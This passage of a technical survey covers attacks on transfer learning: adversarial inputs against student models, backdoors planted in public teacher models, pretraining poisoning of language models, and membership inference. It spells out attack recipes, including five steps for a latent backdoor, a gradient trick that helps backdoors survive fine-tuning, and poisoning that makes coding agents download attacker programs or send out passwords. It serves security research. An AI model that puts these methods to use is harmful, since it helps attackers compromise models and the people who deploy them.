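None of these methods carries over directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by 1% as they can a pixel, and replacing a word may alter the meaning or stand out as a mistake. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked students built on two public teachers: GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and BERT, which represents a whole sentence in context. Their attacker first sends the student a limited number of queries and sees its confidence scores.

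For GloVe students, the attacker uses those answers to train a shadow model that estimates how strongly each word influences the student towards each class. The attacker then combines these estimates with GloVe's representations to choose which words to change. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of texts the attacker wants to alter. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time on film reviews and 80% on fake-news detection, both with two classes. On newsgroup posts, they succeeded 75% of the time with six classes and 41% with twenty. Shortening genuine news articles was enough to make a BERT student label 78% of them as fake.

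Pal and Tople conclude that transfer learning makes students more vulnerable, but their evidence is weak. They compare their success rates with those of earlier attacks on models built without a teacher, so both the attack and the model differ. They also attribute their results to "unintended features", such as the length of an article, which a student may learn from its own training data as easily as from the teacher. A classifier trained from scratch on news in which the fake articles happened to be short would presumably make the same mistake. If the student learns these features from its own data, that would also explain why full fine-tuning, dropout and training on adversarial examples failed to stop their attacks.

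*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a better outcome from training on adversarial examples. The researchers fine-tuned language models in turn on datasets of hate speech, political bias and gender bias, and attacked them with two standard programs, including TextFooler. When adversarial texts made up 10% of the training data, the models resisted attack much better but lost some accuracy on ordinary text. The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn to ignore particular substitutions and still rely on the length of an article.

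### Full fine-tuning as protection

Wang and colleagues' results on flowers suggest that an owner can protect a student from the attack by training every layer, but the targeted attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time on the student that they fine-tuned only briefly in their tests of commercial tutorials. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested this more systematically by training students of one teacher, ResNet-18, in several ways for each of five tasks, so that only the training method varied within a task. They attacked every student with Rezaei and Liu's one-neuron method, modified so that no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded if the student gave any wrong label to a picture that it had labelled correctly before. The table gives the attack's success rate, followed by the student's accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

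| Task | Only last layer trained | Full fine-tuning | Trained from random weights | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96.06% (84.22%) | 89.36% (81.84%) | 5.99% (70.77%) | 9.83% (78.11%) |
| Bird species | 96.47% (67.02%) | 50.33% (77.67%) | 6.14% (69.76%) | 3.41% (79.03%) |
| Human actions | 92.49% (73.64%) | 73.75% (77.19%) | 5.82% (51.90%) | 7.16% (79.07%) |
| Indoor scenes | 88.95% (72.54%) | 54.75% (75.37%) | 6.73% (59.93%) | 11.08% (76.79%) |
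| Flowers | 86.40% (88.52%) | 14.07% (95.71%) | 3.00% (87.38%) | 2.86% (95.59%) |

Full fine-tuning lowered the attack's success on every task, but by very different amounts, with the smallest drop for dogs and the largest for flowers. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, on which the teacher had already trained, so fine-tuning probably had little to change. Chin and colleagues measured how far each student's weights and representations had moved from the teacher's, and found that the attack succeeded less often as that distance grew.

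A limit of 0.4 per pixel is far above the limit of about 0.03 commonly used in other studies, and it allows changes that can be easy to see. Even so, the students trained from random weights mislabelled only 3% to 7% of the altered pictures. Large pixel changes alone therefore don't explain the failures of the other students, which all started from the teacher's weights.

Renofeation, the method in the last column, is meant to keep the benefit of the teacher without using its weights. The owner starts from random weights and trains the student both to do its task and to produce representations similar to the teacher's on the training pictures. To stop the student from imitating the teacher too closely, the owner drops 10% of the features at random during training and averages the weights from many points late in training. On every task except dogs, the student was about as accurate as with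 full fine-tuning, or more accurate. Renofeation takes longer to train (90,000 rounds from random weights, against 30,000 for fine-tuning) and needs more data. With all the bird pictures, it was slightly more accurate than the best fine-tuning method, but with a third of them it was 1.7 percentage points less accurate. Chin and colleagues tested the defence only against this attack, so it is a reasonable guess, but untested, that it also works against representation matching.

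### Other defences and their costs

An owner can try to disrupt the altered pictures before they reach the student, which avoids retraining it. Wang and colleagues' method, input dropout, deletes a random share of each picture's pixels, classifies what is left, repeats this three times and takes the majority label. It works because the attacker has tuned the changes so finely that a few missing pixels can spoil them. But deleting just 2% of the pixels cut the iris student's accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, while more than half of the targeted attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knows about the defence can also make the altered pictures more resistant to it by including random deletions in the optimisation.

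Wang and colleagues' preferred defence is to retrain the student so that it differs from its teacher. The owner unfreezes every layer and trains the student on its usual data, while requiring its representations of the training pictures at layer K to differ from the teacher's by at least a set amount. Neurons that strongly influence the next layer count for more in measuring this difference. On faces, this took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. On irises, accuracy rose to 91.0% and the success rate of targeted attacks fell to 12.6%, but non-targeted attacks still succeeded 94.83% of the time.

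Both defences do little to stop non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the model assigns any wrong label. This is probably because the altered image still leaves the region of its own class, even though it no longer reaches the target's representation.

Wu and colleagues designed a defence against non-targeted attacks. For each pair of classes, the owner prunes the teacher's connections that matter least for telling the two apart, then trains a small extra classifier from what remains. Pruning makes these classifiers differ from the teacher and from one another. When the student labels a picture "Alice", the system picks five of the classifiers that compare Alice with somebody else, and rejects the picture if any of the five gives a different label. The table compares the defences on face recognition, using each group's own measurements.

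| Defence | Tested by | Accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Input dropout, about 40% of pixels | Wang and colleagues | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Retraining away from the teacher | Wang and colleagues | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| None | Wu and colleagues | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Input dropout | Wu and colleagues | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
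| Retraining away from the teacher | Wu and colleagues | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Pruned classifiers | Wu and colleagues | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% |

The two groups' results for dropout differ so much that Wu and colleagues must have used a much harsher setting, which makes their comparison unfair to dropout. Their own defence is the only one in the table that stops most non-targeted attacks, but it raises the share of ordinary pictures that the system misclassifies or rejects from about 2% to more than 8%. It also increases the time needed to classify one picture on a single processor core from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds. With 83 people, the defence has to prepare for 3,403 pairs, although its classifiers share most of their weights and need only 3% more memory.

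These figures assume that the attacker doesn't know about the pruned classifiers, but Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who do. Those who knew the method but not how heavily the owner had pruned each layer reached 10.1% targeted and 40.0% non-targeted success. Those who could rebuild the pruned classifiers exactly reached 26.2% and 80.1%. Wu and colleagues seem to have measured this against a single pruned classifier, and fooling five at random should be harder. But their conclusion that the defence stays robust when the attacker knows about it is too confident, given the 80.1% non-targeted success rate.

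### Students of current encoders

Recent experiments mostly concern large public encoders, which owners use for many tasks besides classification. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, studied 18 of them, including several versions of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Their attacker knows the encoder but not the task, and so has no target class. Instead of pulling the picture towards another picture's representation, the attacker pushes it as far as possible from its own. The optimisation minimises

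cos(T(x′) − μ, T(x_s) − μ)

where cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and μ is the average representation of a sample of pictures. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders give all pictures broadly similar representations, which would hide the differences between them. The attack takes 50 steps and changes no pixel by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. One altered picture could then mislead both a classifier and a segmentation model, which marks the outlines of objects, built on the same frozen encoder. An attack designed for one of these tasks did more damage there but carried over poorly to the other.

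*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports a similar result from a different attack, which disrupts attention, the step in which such encoders combine information from different parts of a picture. The encoders included CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack affected classification, captioning, image search, segmentation and depth estimation.

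Pulfer and colleagues attacked a classifier and a segmentation model that both kept the encoder frozen. Wang and colleagues had found this arrangement the most vulnerable in 2018. Students with frozen encoders have probably become more common as encoders have improved. Students with low-rank adapters may be vulnerable too, since they still contain the teacher's published weights.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are students in a looser sense. Their developers connect a public image encoder to a language model through a small trained component. According to *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), four popular open models all use an encoder from either CLIP or its relative EVA-CLIP, and an attacker can get CLIP's weights from public copies without knowing anything about the language model. *PA-Attack* (2026) describes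 an attack on such encoders that reduced the models' scores by an average of 75.1% across several tasks. That figure isn't comparable with the success rates on faces or irises, because a lower captioning score doesn't mean that the attacker obtained a particular wrong answer.

A failed attack gives some evidence that further training of the encoder matters. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that adversarial images made with the encoders of two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, had little success against other models, even with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The representations of these two encoders had moved far from those of standard encoders such as CLIP, which the paper attributes to heavy further training. Here the attacker started from the altered encoders and targeted other models, the reverse of the usual situation, but the result fits Chin and colleagues' finding that attacks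 fail as two models become less similar.

Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning protects a student. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) lists persistence after fine-tuning as a property of its attack, which aims to make any student of a public encoder predict a label the attacker has chosen, without access to the student's task. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind sought only to cause errors. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) likewise assumes attackers whose images still work after fine-tuning. Chin and colleagues' results are consistent with both views, since the attack's success rate after full fine-tuning was 89% on dogs and 14% on flowers. An owner therefore cannot show that a student is safe just by reporting that every layer was trainable.

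Newer defences try to avoid the drawbacks of earlier ones. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* aims to protect students without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures or adding computation beyond normal fine-tuning, and to produce one hardened encoder that owners can reuse for many tasks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) leaves the student unchanged and screens its inputs. Its researchers observed that altered pictures gather in one region of CLIP's representation space, even when the changes are invisible, and they flag any picture that falls close to a set of text prompts describing that region. The detector needs no information about the attack or the student. But CLIP is public too, so an attacker who knows about the detector could constrain the optimisation to keep the altered picture out of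 that region, much as attackers can prepare for input dropout.

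## Experiments that tamper with the teacher: backdoors

A backdoor attacker changes the teacher before the victim downloads it, whereas representation matching uses an unmodified teacher and changes the input. The backdoor attacker needs no access to the victim's data or training. But because the student doesn't exist yet, the attacker has to guess which classes it will have and which layers its owner will freeze, and the planted behaviour has to survive whatever training follows.

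In most experiments, researchers plant a backdoor in a teacher, then train a student from it on clean data, as an unsuspecting owner would. They measure how often the student gives the attacker's label to inputs that carry the trigger. They also measure its accuracy on ordinary inputs, because an owner would discard a student that performed badly. The researchers choose how thoroughly to retrain the student, and that choice can determine whether the backdoor survives.

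### A trigger for a class the teacher doesn't have

A conventional backdoor ties the trigger to one of the model's output classes. Transfer learning disrupts it because the student's owner discards the layer that holds those classes. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with a latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to an internal representation instead.

Suppose an attacker wants any face with a certain sticker to pass as Alice, who works for a company that plans to install face recognition. The public teacher recognizes celebrities, and Alice isn't one of them. The attacker prepares the teacher in five steps:

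1. Replace the teacher's last layer with one that includes a class for Alice, and retrain the teacher on photographs of her and of other people.
2. Choose a layer k and design the trigger. Its place and shape are fixed (in the experiments, a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the picture). The attacker calculates the colours that bring the layer-k representation of any picture with the trigger as close as possible to the representations of Alice's photographs.
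3. Adjust the teacher's weights to close the remaining distance.
4. Put the teacher's original last layer back, so that no output class refers to Alice.
5. Publish the teacher, with the usual advice about which layers to freeze, and make sure that the advice covers at least the first k.

The company then activates the backdoor by adding Alice as a class and training on genuine photographs of her.

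In the third step, the attacker minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·D(T_k(x′), φ)

over many pictures x with correct labels y. F is the whole teacher and ℓ its ordinary classification error, so the first term keeps the teacher accurate. In the second term, x′ is the picture with the trigger added, φ is the average representation of Alice's photographs at layer k, D is the mean squared difference, and λ sets how much this term counts. The second step uses almost the same distance but varies the trigger's colours and leaves the weights alone. It is not optional. When Yao and colleagues skipped it and used random patterns on traffic signs, fewer than 20% of the attacks succeeded.

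The flower classifier, where a tulip has the representation (1, 2), shows why the student inherits the backdoor. If the attacker has altered T so that every picture with the trigger also gets a representation near (1, 2), any student that recognizes real tulips will label those pictures "tulip", whatever values of W and b the owner has trained. The trigger therefore becomes more reliable as the student becomes more accurate.

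As with representation matching, the argument fails if the owner trains any of the first k layers. An attacker therefore wants k to be small, but Yao and colleagues could not make it very small. In their four tasks, the earliest layer that worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer, both near the end of the network. Early layers output so many values (about 25,000 in VGG-Face) that the optimisation often failed to converge. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to use an earlier layer.

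The table gives their results. The first success column shows attacks where the attacker had 3 to 50 pictures of the target class, and the second shows attacks where the attacker had one. The last column gives the student's accuracy on clean pictures, with the accuracy of a student trained from the untampered teacher in brackets.

| Student's task | Teacher's task | Frozen layers | Success, several pictures | Success, one picture | Accuracy |
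|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 | Digits 0–4 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| 17 US traffic signs | 43 German traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| 65 faces | Other people's faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises of 520 people | Faces | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

Yao and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the face student lost 5.6 percentage points. An owner who trained a second student from a clean copy of the teacher would notice the drop, but an owner with only the tampered copy would probably attribute it to the data.

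In these tests, the attacker's pictures came from the same source as the student's training data. A real attacker would have to use other pictures, so Yao and colleagues also tried smartphone photographs of American stop signs, which gave 100% success. Five portraits from the internet, cropped to the iris, gave 90.8%. For a student that recognized politicians from video frames, ten low-resolution portraits of the target gave 99.8%. Yao and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president and plants a trigger for each likely candidate. Success stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

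### Removing a latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues tested four defences on the face task. The first, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change that would make a model assign every picture to a given class, and repeats this for each class. A class that needs an unusually small change probably has a trigger. The method can't find Alice's trigger in the teacher, which has no class for her. In the student, it reconstructed a pattern that looked quite different from the real trigger. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because the method searches from the picture through to the final label, while their manipulation stops at a middle layer.

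The second defence, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons that contribute least on clean pictures and then retrains the student. The attack began to weaken only after a quarter of the neurons were deleted, and accuracy was below 11.5% by the time the defence worked. Blurring every picture before classification did better, but accuracy fell below 65% when the attack's success was brought below 20%.

The fourth defence is to train more layers. With the backdoor at layer 14 of 16, the attack's success rate fell to 0% as soon as the owner trained any layer before the fourteenth, so fine-tuning can remove a latent backdoor completely. However, accuracy fell as Yao and colleagues trained more layers on the same data, much as it had for Wang and colleagues' face-recognition student models in 2018.

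An owner also doesn't know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues suggest that the owner estimate the earliest layer where the attack is feasible, if necessary by attacking a copy of the teacher, and then train the layers after it. Judging by their results, the owner has to train earlier layers too, because training only the later ones leaves the trigger's representation as the attacker made it.

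### Neurons that cleaning leaves alone

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, designed their attack to evade two defences, pruning and retraining. They observed that pruning deletes the neurons that clean inputs hardly ever activate, whereas retraining on clean inputs barely changes them, because a neuron that stays inactive receives no updates. The backdoor is therefore best placed in neurons that clean inputs activate rarely, but not so rarely that a defender would prune them.

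To find these neurons, the attacker ranks the teacher's neurons by their average activity on public data and prunes a copy of the teacher, starting with the least active. The attacker chooses the neurons that are pruned while the copy's accuracy is between 90% and 70%, since a defender who wants a usable model will presumably have stopped pruning by then. The attacker also retrains the copy on clean data to check that the chosen neurons change little.

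The attacker then calculates a trigger that drives the chosen neurons to high values and gets past an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce ordinary inputs, and defenders use it to screen inputs because it reproduces unusual ones badly. The calculation gives a weight of 0.7 to driving the neurons and 0.3 to getting past the autoencoder.

Finally, the attacker retrains part of the teacher on inputs with and without the trigger. Wang, Nepal and colleagues assume that the original training data is unavailable, so they make a substitute input for each class. They start from an average of public samples and adjust it until the teacher assigns it to that class with a confidence close to 1.

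They tested this on faces, brain scans and electrocardiograms, which record heartbeats as a time series. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded on faces and heartbeats with all three steps and with one left out. The last two rows are for a model with the relevant defence.

| Version of the attack | Faces | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| Neurons chosen at random | 48.2% | 45.1% |
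| Trigger designed without the autoencoder | 0% | 45.4% |
| Retraining that ignores pruning and fine-tuning | 31.5% | 38.2% |

Pruning stopped the full attack on faces only after a defender deleted more than 86% of the neurons, which left the model less than 20% accurate. Against a simpler version, without the neuron selection or special retraining, pruning cut the attack's success rate to 10% while lowering accuracy by only 5%. On brain scans, the trigger made the model label tumours as normal 93.2% of the time, but the model was only 76.1% accurate to begin with, and its data came from 253 original scans.

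This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive pruning, but weaker evidence about transfer learning. Wang, Nepal and colleagues assume, as Yao and colleagues do, that the attacker knows which layers the owner froze. They also compare two ways of tuning the system. With one, the attack's success rate reached 98%, while the other sometimes defeated the attack. However, they call the same arrangement "full" tuning in one sentence and "partial" in another. They say the threat is to developers who don't fine-tune the teacher on large-scale data.

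### One chosen picture instead of a pattern

In the model-reuse attack of Ji and colleagues, the trigger is one chosen input, with no added pattern. To choose which of the teacher's weights to edit, they first score each value in the input's representation by taking its average over noisy copies of the input and dividing by the standard deviation. A value with a high score is both large and steady, so a classifier is likely to rely on it. They do the same for the reference picture from the class they want. Within one layer, they then change only the weights that strongly affect how close the two pictures are on the high-scoring values but hardly affect the reference picture's own representation.

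They tested the attack on students whose owners had trained every layer:

| Student's task | Attack success | Loss of accuracy on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of skin lesion | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Ten spoken digits | 96% | 0.6 points |
| 500 faces | 97% | 0.3 points |

They also attacked a steering system that combined three cameras, and its steering-angle error for the chosen scene was more than ten times the usual. On skin lesions, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 96% after 400 passes through the training data, so longer training by the owner didn't stop it. Freezing the extractor didn't stop the attack either. On spoken digits with the extractor frozen, the attack succeeded every time, and the student was also about 12 points less accurate.

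Full fine-tuning thus removed Yao and colleagues' backdoor but barely affected Ji and colleagues' attack. One likely reason is that Ji and colleagues' attack only has to move a single picture across a boundary, while a latent backdoor has to pull every picture with the trigger into the same small region, which may shift when the early layers change. The choice of layer also matters. Ji and colleagues found that editing a middle layer worked best, because fine-tuning easily overwrites changes close to the output, while changes close to the input have to be large and so damage accuracy. The two groups used different tasks and training settings, so the gap might be smaller if both attacks were tested on the same student.

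The trade-off for this persistence is that the attack is narrow, although it can target several inputs at once. When it targeted ten pictures of skin lesions, the student still mislabelled all ten as planned 90% of the time. Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's precision to the size of modern networks, which have enough spare capacity to memorise an exception without changing how they handle other inputs. The attack's success rate was 28% higher on their full face model than on a copy with half the filters removed. The full model was also 13.3% more accurate, so using a smaller model as a defence would sacrifice considerable accuracy.

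### Poisoned text in pretraining

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can influence a teacher by publishing documents, without access to its weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model also produced gibberish after the phrase.

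The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore matters much more than their share of the text, so developers can't rely on a large volume of clean text to dilute an attack.

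Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They continued training another poisoned model on clean web text, and its backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about why.

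Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. This later training, all on clean data, consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The attacker can replace that program at any time.

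Their results depended heavily on the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on the target company's computers. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of prompts with the path but only 10.5% of those with the rare string. Two smaller models were less susceptible, issuing the command for 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts with the path.

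Poison written as ordinary prose that states the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, usually worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger. Hu and colleagues think the prose gives the model a belief it can apply in many situations, whereas a sample conversation teaches it a response in one format.

Clean training made this backdoor usable. The model rarely issued the command before supervised fine-tuning because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and success with the ordinary path rose to 92.0%. In this respect the attack resembles a latent backdoor, which does nothing until the owner trains the student.

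To reproduce the main result, an attacker would need to supply 100 million tokens, a share of 0.1%. That is about 240 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that the largest model still sometimes issued the command when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used, but the behaviour is far more harmful.

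### Tampered language models

An attacker can also supply a finished model that already contains the backdoor, as in Yao and colleagues' attack. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this with three public programming models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They trained each model to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker whenever it came across a certain comment in the code. They then trained the models further, as a developer would, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean programming tasks followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

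Here, fine-tuning accounted for most of the backdoor removal. The table compares these results with those for Hu and colleagues' largest model. "Strengthened" refers to a version of the attack that Zhan and colleagues built to resist fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | Attempts per prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, ordinary path | 32 | Low | 92.0% | 92.7% |
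| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 32 | Low | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 1 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 1 | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion, strengthened | 1 | – | 74% | 76% |

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, their 92.7% success rate would mean only about 8% per attempt, and the 7% that Zhan and colleagues measured on their largest model would rise to about 90% over 32 attempts. Prompts probably differ in susceptibility, which would make the 8% higher and the 90% lower. Still, a backdoor that survives in 7% of cases is a serious risk in an agent that handles thousands of files.

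Reinforcement learning removed very little of the backdoor in either study. Zhan and colleagues used 100 prompts for each measurement, so a change of one or two percentage points is not meaningful. They found one larger increase, from 6% to 12%, in the 30-billion-parameter model when the trigger came early in the task, and they have no explanation for it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with every increase in model size, but Zhan and colleagues' survived best in the middle-sized model.

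To explain why some backdoors outlast fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues look at the effect of a single clean training step. It can be written approximately as

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η g_b·g_c

L_b is the backdoor loss, which is small when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's chosen behavior. The gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss with respect to the weights are g_b and g_c, and η is the step size. Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes g_b·g_c positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. An attacker therefore wants a low initial backdoor loss and gradients that point in similar directions. The strengthened attack trains the model for both before release, using the attacker's own programming tasks, and it raised the backdoor's survival after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%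 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack that aims for the same agreement between gradients through the choice of trigger words. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), which presents that attack, tests backdoors with two rounds of clean training. The first uses examples of the task in which the attacker planted the backdoor, and the second uses unrelated programming and mathematics problems. The paper also considers users who take steps to preserve what the model already knows, since those steps could easily preserve the backdoor as well.

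One weakness in Zhan and colleagues' evidence is that the largest model lost most of its programming ability when they added the backdoor. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the tampering, 6.7% with the backdoor, and 4.7% after all the clean training. A developer who chose the model for programming would surely have noticed and looked for another. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models solved none of the tasks even before the tampering, so their results can't show whether the attack damages a capable model.

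### Checking a teacher before using it

Ordinary tests reveal little about a well-made backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for clean ones, and never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests. Some detection methods look for poisoned examples in the training data, but a student's owner normally doesn't have the teacher's training data. Even the teacher's developer would struggle to filter out poisoned text that reads like routine technical documentation.

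Digital signatures let an owner confirm that a downloaded teacher is the one its developer released. Ji and colleagues object that model files are very large and that converting a model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes its weights by as much as an attack might. Neither objection seems decisive, since checking a signature only requires reading the file once and a developer can sign each version separately. A more serious limit is that a signature protects only against changes made after release. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned text, the genuine model has both the backdoor and a valid signature.

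The remaining defense is further training, which removed the latent backdoor completely once it reached the right layers and cut the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor by at least 80 percentage points. When they continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data, the success rate fell further but never to zero. Many owners won't train that much. Yang and colleagues note that updating every weight is usual only for small models, and that training only some of the weights becomes more practical as models grow. In the extreme case, a student is built on a frozen image encoder, whose weights aren't updated at all. Yao and colleagues' argument implies that any trigger that works inside the encoder will also work in the student.

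## Experiments that test for training records: membership inference

A membership inference attack on transfer learning may test whether a record was in the teacher's training set or the student's, and the attacker may have access to only one of the two models. Researchers have tested which of these combinations work, and they disagree about whether access to the student lets an attacker identify the teacher's training records.

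### Comparing a model with its shadows

Training reduces a classifier's error on its training records, so it is often more confident about them than about similar records it has never seen. High confidence alone proves little, since some pictures are easy to classify. The attacker therefore trains shadow models on known records to learn what difference membership makes. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, do this in four steps:

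1. Collect data that resembles the target's training data, and train a shadow model on part of it.
2. Run all the data through the shadow model, and label each confidence vector "member" or "non-member".
3. Train an attack classifier to tell the two kinds of vector apart.
4. Query the target about the record in question, and give its confidence vector to the attack classifier.

One attack classifier judges every record here. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a separate comparison for each record. As Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, describe it, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record x and half without. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's scores for x and calculates

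LR(x) = p(target's score | x in the training set) / p(target's score | x not in the training set)

Suppose an insurer tests one X-ray against a hospital's student. The insurer converts each model's confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the scores roughly bell-shaped. The scores average 4 for shadow models that trained on the X-ray and 3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The hospital's student scores 4.2, which is e^0.7, or about 2, times as likely if the X-ray was in the training set as if it was not.

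### Measuring success

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Both rise as the attacker lowers the threshold score for flagging a record. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

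An attack can have a high AUC and still be of little use. If every X-ray behaved like the one above, the insurer's AUC would be 0.76. But if the insurer tested 10,000 people, of whom 500 were in the training set, and set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag about nine members and about as many non-members. Another attack might recognize one member in five with certainty and guess about everyone else. Its AUC would be only 0.6, yet it would identify 100 members without error. Recent studies therefore also report the TPR at a low FPR, usually 0.1% or 1%.

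### Four combinations of model and data

Zou and colleagues trained a teacher on Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects, and fine-tuned all its layers to make three students. The attacker could only query the models. The table gives the AUC for each combination of the model queried and the training set tested.

| Model queried | Training set tested | CIFAR100 student | Flowers102 student | PubFig83 student (faces) |
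|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher's | 0.906 (no student involved) | – | – |
| Student | Teacher's | 0.522 | 0.528 | 0.495 |
| Student | Student's | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Teacher | Student's | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |

They call it infeasible to learn about the student's data from the teacher because the teacher was not trained on that data. This needs no experiment, since the teacher's answers would be the same whatever records the owner later used to train the student. If a record happened to be in both training sets, querying the teacher would reveal only that the teacher had trained on it.

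The attack on the student's own data worked well even when the attacker didn't know the student's architecture. With shadow models of a different design, the AUC was between 0.947 and 0.977. But Zou and colleagues did not report the TPR at a low FPR, and their other figures suggest that many of the records the attack flagged were not members. On CIFAR100, it flagged every member, and its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 30% of non-members.

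They also found that the attack on student data weakened as the owner froze more of the network's five blocks, with a sharp drop when the owner froze all five. They say this is because the student is then identical to the teacher. That can't be quite right for a student with its own classes, because its owner still has to train W and b on the student's data.

Because the results for teacher data were near chance, Zou and colleagues concluded that a student "would not leak membership information" about its teacher's training set. Two later groups reported that a student can leak this information.

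### Testing for a person instead of a photograph

Liew and Takahashi (2020), in *FaceLeaks*, also got near-chance results with standard methods before finding a way around the problem. Their private teacher model had been trained to recognize 8,631 people. They attacked three services built on it, all with the teacher's weights frozen. The first returned the teacher's internal representation of a photograph, a list of 512 numbers. The second returned the distance between the representations of two photographs, to indicate whether they showed the same person. The third, a student model that classified photographs of 20 new people, returned a confidence score for each person.

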